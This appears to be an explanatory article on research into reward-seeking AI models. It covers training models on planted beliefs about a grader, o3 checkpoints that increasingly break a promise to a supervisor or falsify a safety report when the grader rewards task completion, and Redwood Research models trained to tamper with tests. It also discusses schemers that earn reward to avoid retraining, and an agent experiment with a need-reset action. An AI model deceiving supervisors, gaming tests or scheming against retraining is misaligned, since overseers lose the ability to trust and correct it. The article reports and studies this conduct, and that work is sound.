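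The researchers taught the model beliefs about the grader's preferences through further training, because a capable model may treat a statement of those preferences in the prompt as a test and act as the tester seems to want. They wrote descriptions of fictional worlds in which, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code. An AI turned each description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, and the researchers trained the model on them. The documents described what the grader preferred but not how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

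Early attempts with only one preference failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply, so it adopted the style. Similarly, a model that cared only about users might learn what the grader liked and assume that users liked it too.

The final method therefore sets the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

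shift toward the grader = (share of answers in style A when the grader prefers A) − (share in style A when the grader prefers B)

A model that followed the grader every time would score 100 percentage points, one that followed users every time would score −100, and one that ignored both would score 0. The styles were harmless alternatives, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was better.

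To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target for the grader and leadership models. It also did so for the user model on the simplest coding test, but on three others that model leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers think it had learned its role poorly. That may be true, but the result also makes a small lean toward the grader hard to interpret.

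They then tested four versions of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, saved at successive points in a long run of reinforcement learning. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader more when its preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two of the others, such as users and the leadership, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The increase in following the grader was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

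The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model can finish a coding task only with a forbidden tool. To get the access it needs, the model must promise a supervisor not to use that tool. It can then break the promise or leave the task undone. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse.

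| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Differences in percentages can mislead when rates are near 0 or 100%, so Højmark and colleagues also compare odds. For the late checkpoint, the belief that the grader rewarded finishing multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by

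(0.87 ÷ 0.13) ÷ (0.09 ÷ 0.91) ≈ 68

The same calculation gives about 2 for the early checkpoint. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a safety report, produced the same pattern.

The late checkpoint broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, and about as often once it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it nearly always gave up the task, even though it had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted it finished. This resembles Turner's pizza test, since the model passed up the task for what it believed would earn reward. A model that simply valued honesty would also have given up the task, but it would not have broken its promise so often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing.

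The quotation marks are a weaker test of how strongly a model pursues reward, because changing them involves no trade-off. Even a slight tendency to follow the grader's opinion would be enough to make the model change them.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack by rewarding them for passing tests on coding tasks. Both had learned to tamper with the tests. On one style choice, the average shift toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned tampering, and a habit of tampering alone would not explain a change in how a model writes a list. So training on one kind of cheating seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to the grader in general. Kimi's much smaller rise shows that this effect can vary a lot between models.

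### How far the result goes

The o3 checkpoints came from a training run aimed at improving capabilities, without safety training, and are not the model OpenAI released. The rise during training was measured in a single run of one family of models. Most of the tasks were short, and the documents may have changed more than the beliefs they were meant to change. For example, both versions of the honesty documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often, perhaps because both discussed honesty.

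A result of zero is also difficult to interpret. The model's behaviour may not depend on the grader, or the model may have failed to recall what it read, which sometimes happened. Future models might also detect that a belief has been planted.

The method also doesn't separate wanting reward for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else. A model might follow the grader because it wants approval, or because it expects low reward to lead to retraining that would change some other goal it has. Either motive would change its behaviour in the same way. Højmark and colleagues accept this and count a model as reward-seeking in either case. They also include seeking the approval of graders and monitors outside training, so their definition is broader than wanting reward as Turner discusses it.

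Even so, the experiment rules out more explanations than a hacking rate can. It is hard to explain how the late checkpoint behaved unless it represented the grader in some way. There is similar evidence from inside other models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

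### Motives that earn the same reward

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research offer a general explanation for why training leaves an AI model's motives uncertain. In their behavioural selection model, a motive gains influence when it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. The reinforcement doesn't depend on the motive behind the behaviour, so motives that produce the same behaviour gain influence equally.

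Suppose developers reward a coding model for passing tests. As Redwood Research describes, at least three kinds of motive could earn close to the highest possible reward:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or something closely tied to being reinforced and kept in use.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, such as power, and earns reward so that training won't remove it.
- A kludge is a bundle of narrower motives, such as liking code that passes tests and liking satisfied users, that together produce highly rewarded behaviour.

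"Fitness" here means success in surviving training, by analogy with success in passing on genes. People have many separate desires, so they look most like kludges.

A model that aimed simply to do what its developers intended could also earn full reward, but only if the grading were perfect. If one of the tests were faulty, a model that cheated to pass it would score higher than one that solved the problem properly.

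Reward alone can't determine which of these motives a model develops, so other factors must matter. A general motive such as reward-seeking applies to every task, so training strengthens it in more situations than it strengthens a liking for passing tests. Scheming is equally general, but it requires an extra step of reasoning about why reward is useful, which the model might lose if it never needs to act on it. What the model learned from human writing also matters. None of these factors is strong enough to show in advance which motive a model will develop.

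The results of the belief-change experiment don't fit a kludge made only of fixed coding habits, but they fit the other possibilities. Both a fitness-seeker and a schemer would follow the grader while they thought it mattered. So would a kludge that wished to please graders in coding tasks but had different wishes elsewhere.

Mallen argues that people who take reward-seekers seriously should take other fitness-seekers seriously too. A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high total reward for the whole piece of work. A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about how strongly training will reinforce its current action. That depends on

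return = next reward + γ × the one after + γ² × the one after that + …

where γ plays the same role as in Q-learning. Developers of language models usually give one reward at the end of a task, and then the two behave identically. They could come apart if developers graded each action separately, and a model that cared only about its current action might be safer, because it is hard to seize control with a single action.

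An influence-seeker wants to keep shaping what the AI does once people are using it, and would sacrifice reward for that. This suggests a test to distinguish it from a reward-seeker, which Mallen calls an "honest test". Developers would put an AI in a sealed-off environment, give it real control over its own training, and truthfully tell it that it has this control. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to release it, while an influence-seeker or a schemer should refrain.

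This is the closest thing in AI to offering a person a safe pleasure electrode. The AI may not believe the offer, which is also a problem in surveys about the experience machine. Developers could also spoil the test by training away every AI that failed it. Mallen warns that this might only teach reward-seekers to distrust the offer, or replace them with influence-seekers and schemers, which would be harder to detect.

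### Agents that could satisfy their own needs

Fullness puts a limit on the pleasure of a meal, so it might seem that capping an artificial reward would keep a learner from neglecting everything else for it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with small simulated agents. Each agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it earned nearly 1 point for doing so quickly. It also had three needs, which were to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time, and the agent's drive D was the sum of their squares:

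D at the start = 3 × 0.5² = 0.75

At every step, the agent earned the amount by which its drive fell, or lost the amount by which it rose. Added up over an episode, everything cancels except the beginning and the end:

total = (D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … = D₀ − final D

Since D can't go below zero, the agent can never earn more than 0.75 by satisfying its needs, however often it does so. Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that instantly reset all three needs to zero. Using it repeatedly would earn back only what the agent had lost while its needs grew again. The best plan was to use it once or twice and still solve the task, which was worth at least 1.46 points, after discounting later rewards, in each of 200 sampled layouts.

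Agents solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20. Agents with the reset kept their needs low and collected 93–96% of the possible 0.75, but earned less than half of what they could have earned by also solving the task.

These agents had not learned to prefer satisfaction to the task, although they resemble the rats that starved while stimulating their own brains. Their choices among the seven actions remained close to random. A random agent would use the reset on one step in seven, or 14% of the time. In the first task, typical rates ranged from 6% to 27% depending on the setting, so some were below chance. Most of the agents had reached the goal by luck early in training but never learned to reach it reliably.

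Metoyer suggests the reset made random behaviour too rewarding. In an episode of 640 steps, a random agent would use the reset about 91 times, which would keep its needs low and earn it almost all of the capped reward. These frequent small rewards may have made the rare reward for reaching the goal harder to learn from. Metoyer did not test this explanation.

A small penalty for using the reset changed how often agents solved the first task. They solved it in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01 points per use, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1 points. Even at 0.1 points, some agents still used the reset occasionally.
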